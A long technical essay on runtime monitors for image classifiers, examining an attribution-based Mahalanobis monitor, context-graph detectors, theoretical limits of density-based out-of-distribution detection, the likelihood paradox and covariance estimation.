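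The paper's cautionary example is the crash of March 18, 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle and as "other", then classified her as a bicycle, as unknown, and as a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the tracker stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never established her trajectory.

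The flickering labels were only one of several failings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the car's operator, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Roy and colleagues tested their monitor only on still images, so their results don't show whether it could detect labels that flicker from one moment to the next.

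### The density the monitor is meant to learn

Let x be the input, y the predicted class and e the explanation, which consists of attributions for the features just before softmax. Roy and colleagues include e because it depends on the network, whereas a density of inputs and labels alone describes only the data. For example, e shows whether a decision rests on a few features or many.

The monitor is supposed to learn the joint density p(x, y, e) from a trusted training set. At runtime, it treats the decision and the explanation as context and computes

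p(x | y, e) = p(x, y, e) / p(y, e).

When the network labels a picture "dog" because of certain features, this density describes how common such a picture is among those the network labels "dog" for the same reasons. The monitor flags the picture if the density is low.

Dividing by p(y, e) changes which cases the monitor flags. If only one training image in a thousand has a certain explanation, the joint density is low for every image with that explanation, but the conditional density can still be high for an image typical of the group. The stated rule would accept that image, while a threshold on the joint density might flag it.

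### Integrated gradients

The monitor computes its explanations with integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A simpler measure of a feature's importance is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. But outputs often level off, and the gradient can then miss a feature's importance. For example, a network with one feature might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the feature is irrelevant, even though it alone raised the output.

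Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ that contains no signal, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. The features' attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

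The SRI monitor needs attributions for hidden features rather than pixels. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) shows that the method extends to hidden layers because the hidden features also trace a path as the input moves away from the baseline.

Other methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of changing the features, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note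 that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of axioms that do single the method out. Roy and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it gave better results, but they publish no figures for the alternatives.

### What the team built

The density model the monitor uses is much simpler than p(x, y, e). In a single pass over the training set, the monitor records the features of every image and computes their mean and covariance for each class. It does the same for the attributions. For a new image, it computes two Mahalanobis distances, one for the features and one for the attributions, using the means and covariances of one class. The description of the method implies that this is the predicted class. The monitor flags the image if either distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding distances in the training data.

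Each class has its own covariance, whereas all classes share one in the 2018 Mahalanobis monitor. Distance and density therefore no longer rank cases in the same order. A case three standard deviations from the centre of a diffuse class has the same distance as one three standard deviations from the centre of a compact class, but a lower density. Distance is arguably the better score for a monitor, because a single density threshold would cause more false alarms in diffuse classes.

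The monitor leaves out parts of the intended density. It does not model the density of the raw input, so it misses anything that the features do not contain. The attribution distance measures how unusual the explanation is for the class, which corresponds to p(e | y) rather than p(x | y, e). The monitor can therefore flag an image just because its explanation is rare, which the stated rule would not do.

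It also ignores correlations between features and attributions. Suppose one feature and one attribution each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A case with a feature value of 1.5 and an attribution of −1.5 passes both tests, since 95% of ordinary values lie within 1.96 of the mean. But the two values usually have the same sign. A single Gaussian over the pair would place this case at a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7 from the mean, while 95% of ordinary pairs lie within 2.45.

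The second Gaussian would add nothing in one common situation, when a class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden features. Integrated gradients then gives each feature's weight times its difference from the baseline, so each attribution is the feature shifted and rescaled, which doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier one-feature example, class B has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1, so the case at 7 has a distance of 5. With a weight of 3 and a baseline of 0, its attribution is 21 and the class's attributions have a mean of 6 and a spread of 3, so the distance is still 5.

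Applying integrated gradients to the softmax probability avoids this duplication, because the probability is not a weighted sum. By completeness, the attributions add up to the network's confidence minus its confidence at the baseline. If a class's training images have an average confidence of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an image with a confidence of 0.70 would have an attribution distance of at least 14.5, even if its attributions were otherwise ordinary. The second Gaussian would therefore partly act as a confidence threshold. Roy and colleagues do not say whether they used the score or the probability.

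### Two tests and their false alarms

Each threshold excludes 5% of the training images, and the monitor flags any image that fails either test, so the combined rate depends on how much the two groups of failures overlap. The rate is 5% if the same images fail both tests, as they would with attributions of a class score, and 10% if no image fails both. If the tests are independent, an image passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the monitor flags 9.75% of the images.

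At ten camera frames a second, a 9.75% false-alarm rate gives about 58 false alarms a minute, nearly twice as many as with one test. Setting both thresholds at the 97.5th percentile would keep the combined rate at or below 5% on the training data. The rate will probably be higher on new images of the same type, because the network and the Gaussians were both fitted to the training images. A separate calibration set would give more realistic thresholds.

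### Results on small photographs

Roy and colleagues tested the density model with three standard image classifiers. ResNet50 and WideResNet classified images from CIFAR-10, and DenseNet classified images from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Each classifier's unfamiliar images came from the other dataset or from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

They compared the monitor with three others. The simplest rejects an image if its softmax confidence is below a threshold. ODIN does the same, but it first divides the class scores by a constant before softmax and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The third is the 2018 Mahalanobis monitor. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each monitor rejected when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, followed by the AUROC of the last two.

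| Familiar images, network | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | SRI | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | SVHN | 44.69 | 63.57 | 72.89 | 83.68 | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | ImageNet | 42.06 | 79.48 | 94.26 | 94.58 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN | 45.46 | 57.14 | 85.86 | 86.86 | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | ImageNet | 79.79 | 79.80 | 99.85 | 97.62 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
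| SVHN, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 69.31 | 69.30 | 97.03 | 93.54 | 0.989 | 0.967 |

The SRI monitor rejected far more unfamiliar images than softmax confidence or ODIN in every setting. It rejected clearly more than the Mahalanobis monitor in one setting, slightly more in two and fewer in two. Both shortfalls were small in percentage points, but in the fourth row the SRI monitor missed 2.38% of the unfamiliar images, about 16 times the Mahalanobis monitor's 0.15%. The Mahalanobis monitor had a higher AUROC in four of the five settings.

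Roy and colleagues give the softmax confidence baseline an AUROC of 0.9731 in the first setting, which would make it the best of the four monitors there. This figure cannot be right and is probably a misprint, because a monitor that rejects only 44.69% of bad cases when it accepts 95% of good ones cannot have an AUROC above 0.9723.

The Mahalanobis monitor took more work to set up. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) describe the setup in *Are all outliers alike?*, an earlier paper from the same group with the same baseline figures. The monitor combined the features of all layers and shifted the pixels of each input before scoring. They tuned it on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes designed to fool the network. The SRI monitor uses one layer and needs neither altered inputs nor artificial examples of bad data. Its similar performance is an advantage for an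 engineer without the means to tune a monitor on such examples.

Roy and colleagues did not report the most important comparison, which is between the same monitor with and without attributions. Kaur and colleagues provide an indirect one. They tested a single Gaussian per class on the last hidden features of a DenseNet trained on SVHN, apparently the same network, since its softmax results are identical. The Gaussians alone rejected 82.99% of CIFAR-10 images and 77.66% of ImageNet images, while the SRI monitor rejected 93.54% and 97.62%. This suggests that the attributions help considerably. However, Kaur and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest class, while the SRI monitor uses the predicted class, so some of the gain may come from that difference. Roy and colleagues also did not fit one Gaussian to features and attributions together, which would have tested the joint-density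 idea itself.

They also left out their group's earlier detector, which combines a Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence and two other measures. Kaur and colleagues had reported higher rejection rates for it than the SRI monitor achieved in all three CIFAR-10 settings, including 85.90% against 83.68% in the first. The tests also omit unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training classes. Kaur and colleagues had used pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble the ships, automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10. With ResNet50, the Mahalanobis monitor rejected only 29% of these and the combined detector 55%, even though both had been trained on a sample of the unfamiliar images. All the tests measure how well a monitor detects images from a different dataset, so they do not show how often the SRI monitor flags wrong answers on familiar images.

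### Objects in the wrong company

A scene can be strange even if every object in it is familiar. For example, an elephant in a living room is unusual, but the elephant's own features may look ordinary. The graph network is meant to detect such cases by estimating how likely an object is given the other objects in the scene and their positions and sizes.

An object detector first draws a box around each object, and each box becomes a node in a graph. Two networks pass information between neighbouring nodes over several rounds, and each then outputs label probabilities for every node. The representation graph passes visual features, while the context graph passes labels, positions and sizes. Training alternates between the two networks until their predictions agree.

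Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, describe the same design in more detail and report the same main results. Their detector compares the graph's label probabilities with those of an ordinary classifier that receives only the contents of the box. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

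KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Suppose the classifier gives an object a 90% chance of being an elephant and a 10% chance of being a sofa. If the graph gives 95% and 5%, the two nearly agree and the score is 0.02. If the graph instead gives 5% and 95% because of the object's surroundings, the score is 2.4 and the detector flags the object.

To test this, the researchers cut objects out of photographs in COCO, a dataset with outlines for 80 types of object, and pasted them into other scenes. Roy and colleagues report 106,060 of these images, while Acharya and colleagues report 106,036. Of the latter, 72,137 show an object in the wrong surroundings, such as a cow indoors or a toaster outdoors, and 33,899 show an object enlarged to two to five times its normal size. The researchers also used 11,155 images of simulated rooms from another group. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the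 misplaced object.

| Method | Pasted objects | Simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.043 | 0.402 |
| Representation graph alone | 0.589 | not reported |
| Both graphs, true boxes and labels | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Both graphs, true boxes, predicted labels | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Both graphs, predicted boxes | 0.771 | not reported |

Roy and colleagues report the 0.980 without mentioning that it requires the true location and label of every object, which a deployed system would not have. With boxes from an object detector, the AUROC falls to 0.771. The drop on simulated rooms suggests that the graph had learned which objects appear together in COCO, and that this transfers poorly to other images.

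The softmax baseline is also much stronger than it looks. Its AUROC of 0.043 is far worse than guessing because misplaced objects almost always had higher confidence than objects in their normal place. Flagging high confidence instead of low would give 0.957, close to the graph network's 0.980. Acharya and colleagues attribute the low figure to the classifier having seen all these types of object in training, but that should give a value near 0.5. Perhaps the pasted objects were easier to recognise because they were large and nothing covered them. It would be wrong to choose the direction of a test after seeing the results, but such good separation from confidence alone suggests that the pasting left clues unrelated to context. Pasting objects into scenes where they do belong would show how much these clues matter. In the simulated rooms, reversing the baseline gives only 0.598, so the graph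 network's advantage there is more convincing, though it too depends on true boxes and labels.

Roy and colleagues evaluated the density model and the graph network separately, so their results do not show how many more errors the two would catch together than either would alone, or how many more false alarms they would raise.

Several members of the team later moved away from learning context from a single dataset. In *Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2025) warn that such context may not generalise, and rely instead on the general knowledge of GPT-4 and other pretrained models. Their method was 87.26% accurate on the pasted images without any training on them, though this figure is not directly comparable with an AUROC. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of current vision models and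 found that they still scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower when objects appeared alongside things they are not usually seen with. The drop was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

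## What theory says a density can reveal

The SRI monitor used a crude approximation of its intended density, so its results don't show what a perfect estimate could achieve. A density model is appealing because it learns from good data alone, so engineers don't have to collect examples of failures, which are rare and seldom resemble future ones. It can also detect a predicted class that doesn't fit the features, such as label A paired with feature value 2 in the one-feature example. Finally, it gives a single score, so one threshold covers unfamiliar inputs, odd internal responses and mismatched outputs.

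### The joint density adds no information to the input

The input x determines everything else the monitor reads, including the attributions. The combinations that can occur therefore lie on a surface within the space of all conceivable combinations, just as the points (x, 2x) form a line in a plane. This surface has no volume, so strictly speaking the full joint distribution has no density in that space.

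This also causes trouble in practice. If x has a variance of 1, a Gaussian fitted to the pairs (x, 2x) has variances 1 and 4 and covariance 2. This covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Programmers usually get around this by adding a small constant to the variances. Including 2x then leaves the distance almost exactly the same as for x alone.

Suppose good inputs have density p(x) and bad inputs have density q(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the ratio p(x)/q(x) detects the most bad inputs at any given false alarm rate. The network applies the same calculation to good and bad inputs, so including its features and output leaves this ratio unchanged. For any network, the best possible monitor of input, features and output is therefore no better than the best possible monitor of the input alone. A monitor that reads only the features can at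 best match this performance, because different inputs may share the same features.

The gains that joint monitors show in experiments must have other causes, one of which is a better choice of coordinates. Suppose ordinary inputs are points on a ring of radius 5, and the radius has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single Gaussian fitted to the two coordinates has its highest density at the centre of the ring, although no input lies there. If a hidden feature computes the radius, a Gaussian that includes this feature puts the centre 50 standard deviations from the mean radius. An exact density model of the two coordinates would also reject the centre, but the feature lets a simple model do so. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a model of the wrong shape has its highest density at zero, a highly atypical value.

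Another cause is that the density is fitted with true labels but scored with predicted ones. Suppose a faulty network assigns every feature value below 3 to class A, when the correct boundary is 0. If the engineer fits the density to the network's predictions, a feature value of 2 with label A gets a novelty score of 1.6, which looks normal. With true labels, the same pair scores 9.6. The monitor then acts as a second classifier, and it helps where its simple model of the classes is right and the network is wrong. Features may also be easier to model than inputs because there are fewer of them.

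Even a perfect joint density is the wrong quantity for predicting errors. The chance that a prediction y is correct is p(x, y)/p(x), where p(x, y) is the joint density of inputs and true labels. In the one-feature example, the prediction at value 7 has a higher novelty score than the one at value 0 (14.1 versus 3.6), even though it is also more likely to be correct (almost 100% versus 50%).

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any score, there is some source of bad inputs that the score detects no better than chance. In the paper's example, two independent features each follow a standard bell curve, and a fault flips the sign of the second feature whenever it differs from the sign of the first. The flip doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so it doesn't change the point's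 density, and even a perfect density model has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A monitor that checked whether the signs match would reach 0.75. An engineer therefore has to decide which faults matter before choosing a score.

### Changing the coordinates changes the density

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that a detector with unlimited data should give the same verdict on two descriptions of a case if they contain the same information. Density-based detection violates this principle because its verdict can change with the description.

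Densities depend on the units, and a change of coordinates can change the units by a different amount at each point. Let an invertible function f replace x with z = f(x). A short interval of width dx around x contains probability p(x)dx. The function stretches the interval to a width of |f′(x)|dx, but the probability inside stays the same. The new density is therefore

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

With several features, the determinant from the normalizing-flow formula, called the Jacobian determinant, takes the place of |f′(x)|.

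Suppose f is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x. Its slope is the density p(x), so the transformed density is p(x)/p(x), which is 1 everywhere. In these coordinates, no case is rarer than any other. The same works for many features if we transform them one at a time, using each feature's cumulative distribution conditional on the features before it.

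A non-negative feature x with density e^(−x) often takes small values and rarely takes large ones. The same feature can also be described by its cumulative distribution function, u = 1 − e^(−x), or by z = √u, which has density 2z. The table shows three cases in all three descriptions. Its last column gives the density divided by that of a broader background, 0.1e^(−x/10).

| Value of x | Density of x | Density of u | Density of z | Ratio to background |
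|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.62 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.59 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

A monitor that uses x flags the value 5 first, one that uses z flags 0.1 first, and one that uses u cannot rank the cases. They differ even though x, u and z each determine the other two and the density is exact in every column.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. For data with two or more features, they also construct a transformation that swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one without changing the overall distribution, so knowing that distribution does not help identify unusual points. A flow that maps familiar data exactly to a standard Gaussian may therefore place a given unusual point at the centre or in the tail.

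Ordinary pixel values can cause the same problem. In an artificial image by Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all pixels are shades of black spread over a cube of colour values 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, and all the white pixels fall in a cube 1 unit wide, with a thousandth of the volume. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) White and black therefore have the same density, about 0.001, so a density threshold accepts the white pixels even though they stand out to the eye, and flags only a dark grey barely distinguishable from black.

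A linear change of coordinates is harmless because it divides all densities by the same number, which preserves their ranking. Taking the logarithm of a feature alters the ranking. Boxes have an advantage over densities because a box whose limits are transformed with the features still contains the same cases after any change that preserves the order of values in each feature.

Zhang and colleagues object that the density is zero at any point outside the support, the region where familiar data can occur. Changing coordinates divides the density by a Jacobian, which leaves it at zero, so a perfect density would separate the two sources in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any amount of Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. The objection does not apply to Gaussian monitors anyway, because their densities are never zero.

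A density ratio avoids the problem, because both densities are divided by the same Jacobian, which cancels. The last column of the table would therefore be the same for x, u and z. But the engineer has to choose a background density, which means guessing how unfamiliar cases are distributed. A threshold on the density alone makes this choice implicitly, since it is equivalent to a threshold on a ratio whose background is uniform in whatever coordinates the engineer uses. Smyth made the same choice explicitly when he gave the antenna's unknown state a uniform density.

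### House numbers that score as more familiar than animals

The best-known failure of density monitors was reported in 2018. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then scored the house numbers of SVHN. They reported bits per dimension, which is the novelty score in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of pixel values. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, so the flow on average gave house numbers a higher density than new images of the kind it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of 2^3,300 in density. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for this pair, far worse than guessing.

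Nalisnick and colleagues also found this result, often called the likelihood paradox, with two other kinds of image model, and with a flow trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It persisted throughout training and when they averaged five flows. Images of a single uniform colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect runs in only one direction.

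Their explanation is that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. For a simplified version of the flow, they used an approximation to show that this difference in variance alone predicts a higher density for house numbers, whatever the flow's weights. Fading images towards grey raised their density, as the explanation predicts.

The same effect occurs with a Gaussian whose density is known exactly. Suppose every coordinate has mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 0.5 for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so they score on average 0.375 lower per coordinate. The AUROC of the exact density is 0.30 with one coordinate and 0.02 with ten. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also reports that a simple multivariate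 Gaussian can reproduce the failures of deep image models.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula that separates the causes. Let P be the familiar source, Q the unfamiliar one and M the model. The average log density of familiar inputs minus that of unfamiliar inputs equals

KL(Q, M) − KL(P, M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is a source's entropy, the average novelty score that its inputs would receive from its own true density. A source of varied, detailed images has high entropy. The density ranks the sources correctly, on average, when the total is positive. In the Gaussian example, the model is perfect, so KL(P, M) is 0. KL(Q, M) is 0.318 per coordinate, but the entropy of Q is 0.693 lower than that of P, so the total is −0.375. The unfamiliar source, Q, therefore gets a lower average novelty score than P because it is simpler,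 even though it differs from the model.

If each coordinate contributes a similar deficit, the total deficit grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Kim and colleagues proved a version of this and tested it by compressing images to fewer components. With CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) as the familiar source and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, reducing the components from 1,024 to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35. With the two sources swapped, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86. More dimensions thus strengthen whichever ranking the entropies imply.

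### Typical sets or estimation error

The flow never generates a house number, even though it gives house numbers such high densities. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain this with the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, samples lie about 55 units from the centre, and hardly any lie within 53. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. Inputs with half the standard deviation lie about 28 units out, where the density is higher than it is for ordinary samples.

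This also affects feature monitors. With 100 Gaussian features, 95% of ordinary cases have a squared Mahalanobis distance between about 74 and 130. A case at the exact centre has a distance of 0, far below that of any ordinary case, but a monitor with only an upper threshold accepts it.

Zhang and colleagues think the typical set is the wrong explanation because it assumes that images of house numbers lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. They find it more plausible that sampling from that distribution would never produce a house number. The true density of a house number would then be zero, and the flow's high value would be an estimation error.

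The error could be tiny. In their example, the familiar source has a million equally likely images and the unfamiliar source has 10,000. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones gives each unfamiliar image a slightly higher probability than each familiar one. Its average novelty score on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. If the unfamiliar source has only 100 images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the score rises to 13.8156. An engineer who checks the model on new familiar images would not notice such a small difference.

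By the entropy formula, a perfect model's ranking depends on whether the two sources overlap. If they do not, the divergence of Q from the model is infinite, so the model would rank them correctly. But a minute overlap is enough to reverse the order. Each flow's score on test images of its own kind gives a rough estimate of entropy, 3.464 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 4,300 bits. If one in a billion images from the true CIFAR-10 source were a house number, that would add only 30 bits to each house number's score. A perfect density model would still give house numbers a far higher density than animals. Nobody can test a claim about images rarer than one in a billion, so the dispute over the cause may never be settled. Either way, a low novelty score computed from pixels is poor evidence that an image is familiar.

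Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a region can have high density but hold almost no probability. They model familiar data as a thin sheet and simpler data as a thin thread. If both are 0.001 units thick and about 1 unit long, and the thread holds 1% of the probability, its density is still about ten times that of the sheet because it takes up far less volume. They also cite earlier findings that flows concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which would explain why a flow's errors occur on real images from another dataset.

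A density model that fits the data better can be worse at detection. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained Glow model as the true source of images and partly trained a second on 40,000 of its samples. The second model separated the first model's images from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

### Repairs to the score

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a batch of inputs if its average novelty score is far from the training average in either direction. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, with about 1% false alarms. The test fails when two sources have nearly the same scores. A flow trained on celebrity portraits scored CIFAR-10 images almost the same as portraits, so no threshold on the score could separate them. The test is also hard to use in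 a runtime monitor, which often has to judge one input at a time. Successive camera frames could form a batch, but they resemble one another, and the test assumes independent samples.

Other researchers divide the density by that of a background model, which can be trained on altered copies of the familiar images or on general photographs, or derived from an image compressor. If the background matches the unfamiliar source, this is the best possible test. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) therefore defends likelihood ratios as a principled method, where others had presented them as a fix. Kamkari and colleagues instead accept an image only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high. This dimension is the number of directions in which the model's data can vary around the image, so it separates the sheet from the thread.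 *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that most of these repairs still base their decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved applies to each of them.

Kim and Yoon's fix adds noise to every test image, and adds more the less the image resembles stored familiar images, as measured by a separate pretrained network. Noise raises entropy, so dissimilar images no longer get misleadingly high densities. When they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, detection was about as good. They conclude that entropy, rather than the content of the image, determines the ranking. This result also implies that the pretrained network's features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images, while the flow only measured the amount of noise.

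### Densities on features

The remedy closest to runtime monitoring is to model features instead of pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) does this with a classifier that is also an image model. For each image, the method records which units are active in every layer and where the largest values occur, then computes the joint likelihood of this record given the predicted class. CIFAR-10 test images correctly scored highest, averaging −5.66 on a logarithmic scale, compared with −8.16 for house numbers and −17.60 for celebrity portraits. The same model's pixel likelihoods for CIFAR-10 and house numbers largely overlapped. Even the feature scores for CIFAR-100 images overlapped heavily with those for CIFAR-10.

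Kim and colleagues tested a plain density threshold more broadly, using a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets and 10 sets of features that pretrained networks had extracted from images or text. On the tabular datasets, the flow had the best average AUROC of 14 methods, 0.858, and fell below 0.5 on only one. It also beat six other deep-learning methods on 9 of the 10 feature sets. The researchers attribute this to the data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than image pixels. The features of CIFAR-10 images had 512 dimensions and varied in about 23 independent directions, while the pixels had 3,072 dimensions and varied in about 11.

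These results show that the paradox is rare outside pixel space, but detection was sometimes poor. The AUROC was 0.58 on features of house-number images and 0.50, no better than chance, on features of film reviews. Kim and colleagues count a failure as paradoxical only if most other methods do clearly better, so they don't count a dataset on which every method performs poorly.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also argue that likelihood is sound in itself and that its problems come from properties of image space. But Le Lan and Dinh's proof also applies to features. Even if every feature has a clear meaning, rescaling the features can reorder the densities. The success of likelihood on features is an empirical finding about particular networks and has to be checked for each new one.

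### What features leave out

Computing the density from features instead of pixels discards pixel detail that would dominate the score, but it may also discard what makes an input unusual. Suppose a hidden feature is the sum of two input values, and all familiar inputs lie near (1, 1). The input (50, −48) is far from these, but its sum is 2, the same as for (1, 1). If the later layers receive only this sum, their features and the prediction are the same for both inputs, and so is any density computed from them. ReLU units also lose the differences between negative values, because they map them all to zero.

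This loss, called feature collapse, is how an aeroplane can be mistaken for a cat or a dog in the example from Li and colleagues. A density on pixels has the opposite weakness, since the pixels contain the difference but thousands of irrelevant details also influence the score.

Attributions may recover some of the information that the final features have lost, because two inputs with the same final features may reach them by different paths from the baseline. As in the SRI monitor, attributions of a weighted sum of those features would add no information, but attributions of the softmax probability might. In the sum example, even the softmax attributions can't distinguish the two inputs if the baseline is (0, 0), because the sum is the same for both inputs at every step of the path.

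*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* notes that training on negative data, meaning real or generated examples of unfamiliar inputs, can reduce feature collapse. This training changes the network. A monitor's designer can instead use features from earlier layers, which have discarded less information, or add features from a second network trained on a wider range of images. Both options increase the number of values the density model has to describe.

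## How much data and computing a density model needs

Engineers need data to fit the density model, set the threshold, and show that false alarms are rare enough. Each step needs its own examples, because a model gives lower novelty scores to the examples it was fitted to than to new ones. The size of the fitting set depends on the model and grows with each added feature. The sizes of the other two sets depend only on the desired false alarm rate, so a box model needs as many examples for them as a normalizing flow does.

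### Fitting a Gaussian

A Gaussian over d features has d means and a covariance matrix with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. The last hidden layer of a small image classifier may have 512 features, which gives 131,328 distinct entries. For a larger classifier with 2,048 features, the matrix has 2,098,176.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class. Around their mean, 1,300 points vary in at most 1,299 directions, so at least 749 of the 2,048 directions show no variation. The covariance therefore has no inverse, as with the redundant pair (x, 2x), and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) warns that the estimate is already unstable when the number of features is not small compared with the number of examples.

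This instability can make a monitor unreliable even when it seems to have plenty of data. Suppose an engineer fits a Gaussian to 512 features from the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, and the features really are Gaussian. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 512 over the fitting images but 571 over new images of the same class, because the estimated covariance partly reflects chance patterns in the fitting set. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the fitting distances, about 563, is meant to flag 5% of ordinary images but would flag more than half of the new ones. If all ten classes share one covariance, estimated from 50,000 images, a threshold set the same way would flag about 7%. The SRI monitor is exposed to this error because it uses separate covariances and sets its thresholds on the training set.

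### Sharing, reducing and shrinking the covariance

The most common remedy is to use one covariance for all classes. The engineer subtracts each class's mean from its examples, then estimates the covariance from the pooled results. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that this assumes all classes have the same spread as one another in any given direction.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the assumption is false for ImageNet, because the covariances of its 1,000 classes differ by more than chance would explain. Their comparison of the two approaches shows that sharing can still be the better choice. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones.

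| Familiar images | Features | Images per class | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 5,000 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 500 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet | 768 | about 1,300 | 0.793 | 0.707 |

Separate covariances helped only on CIFAR-10, where each class had about ten images per feature. On ImageNet they did much worse, even though the method pulled each class's covariance towards the average. A thousand separate covariances have 295 million entries, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. Keeping only each class's variances, which takes 768,000 numbers, gave an AUROC of 0.806, slightly better than the shared covariance.

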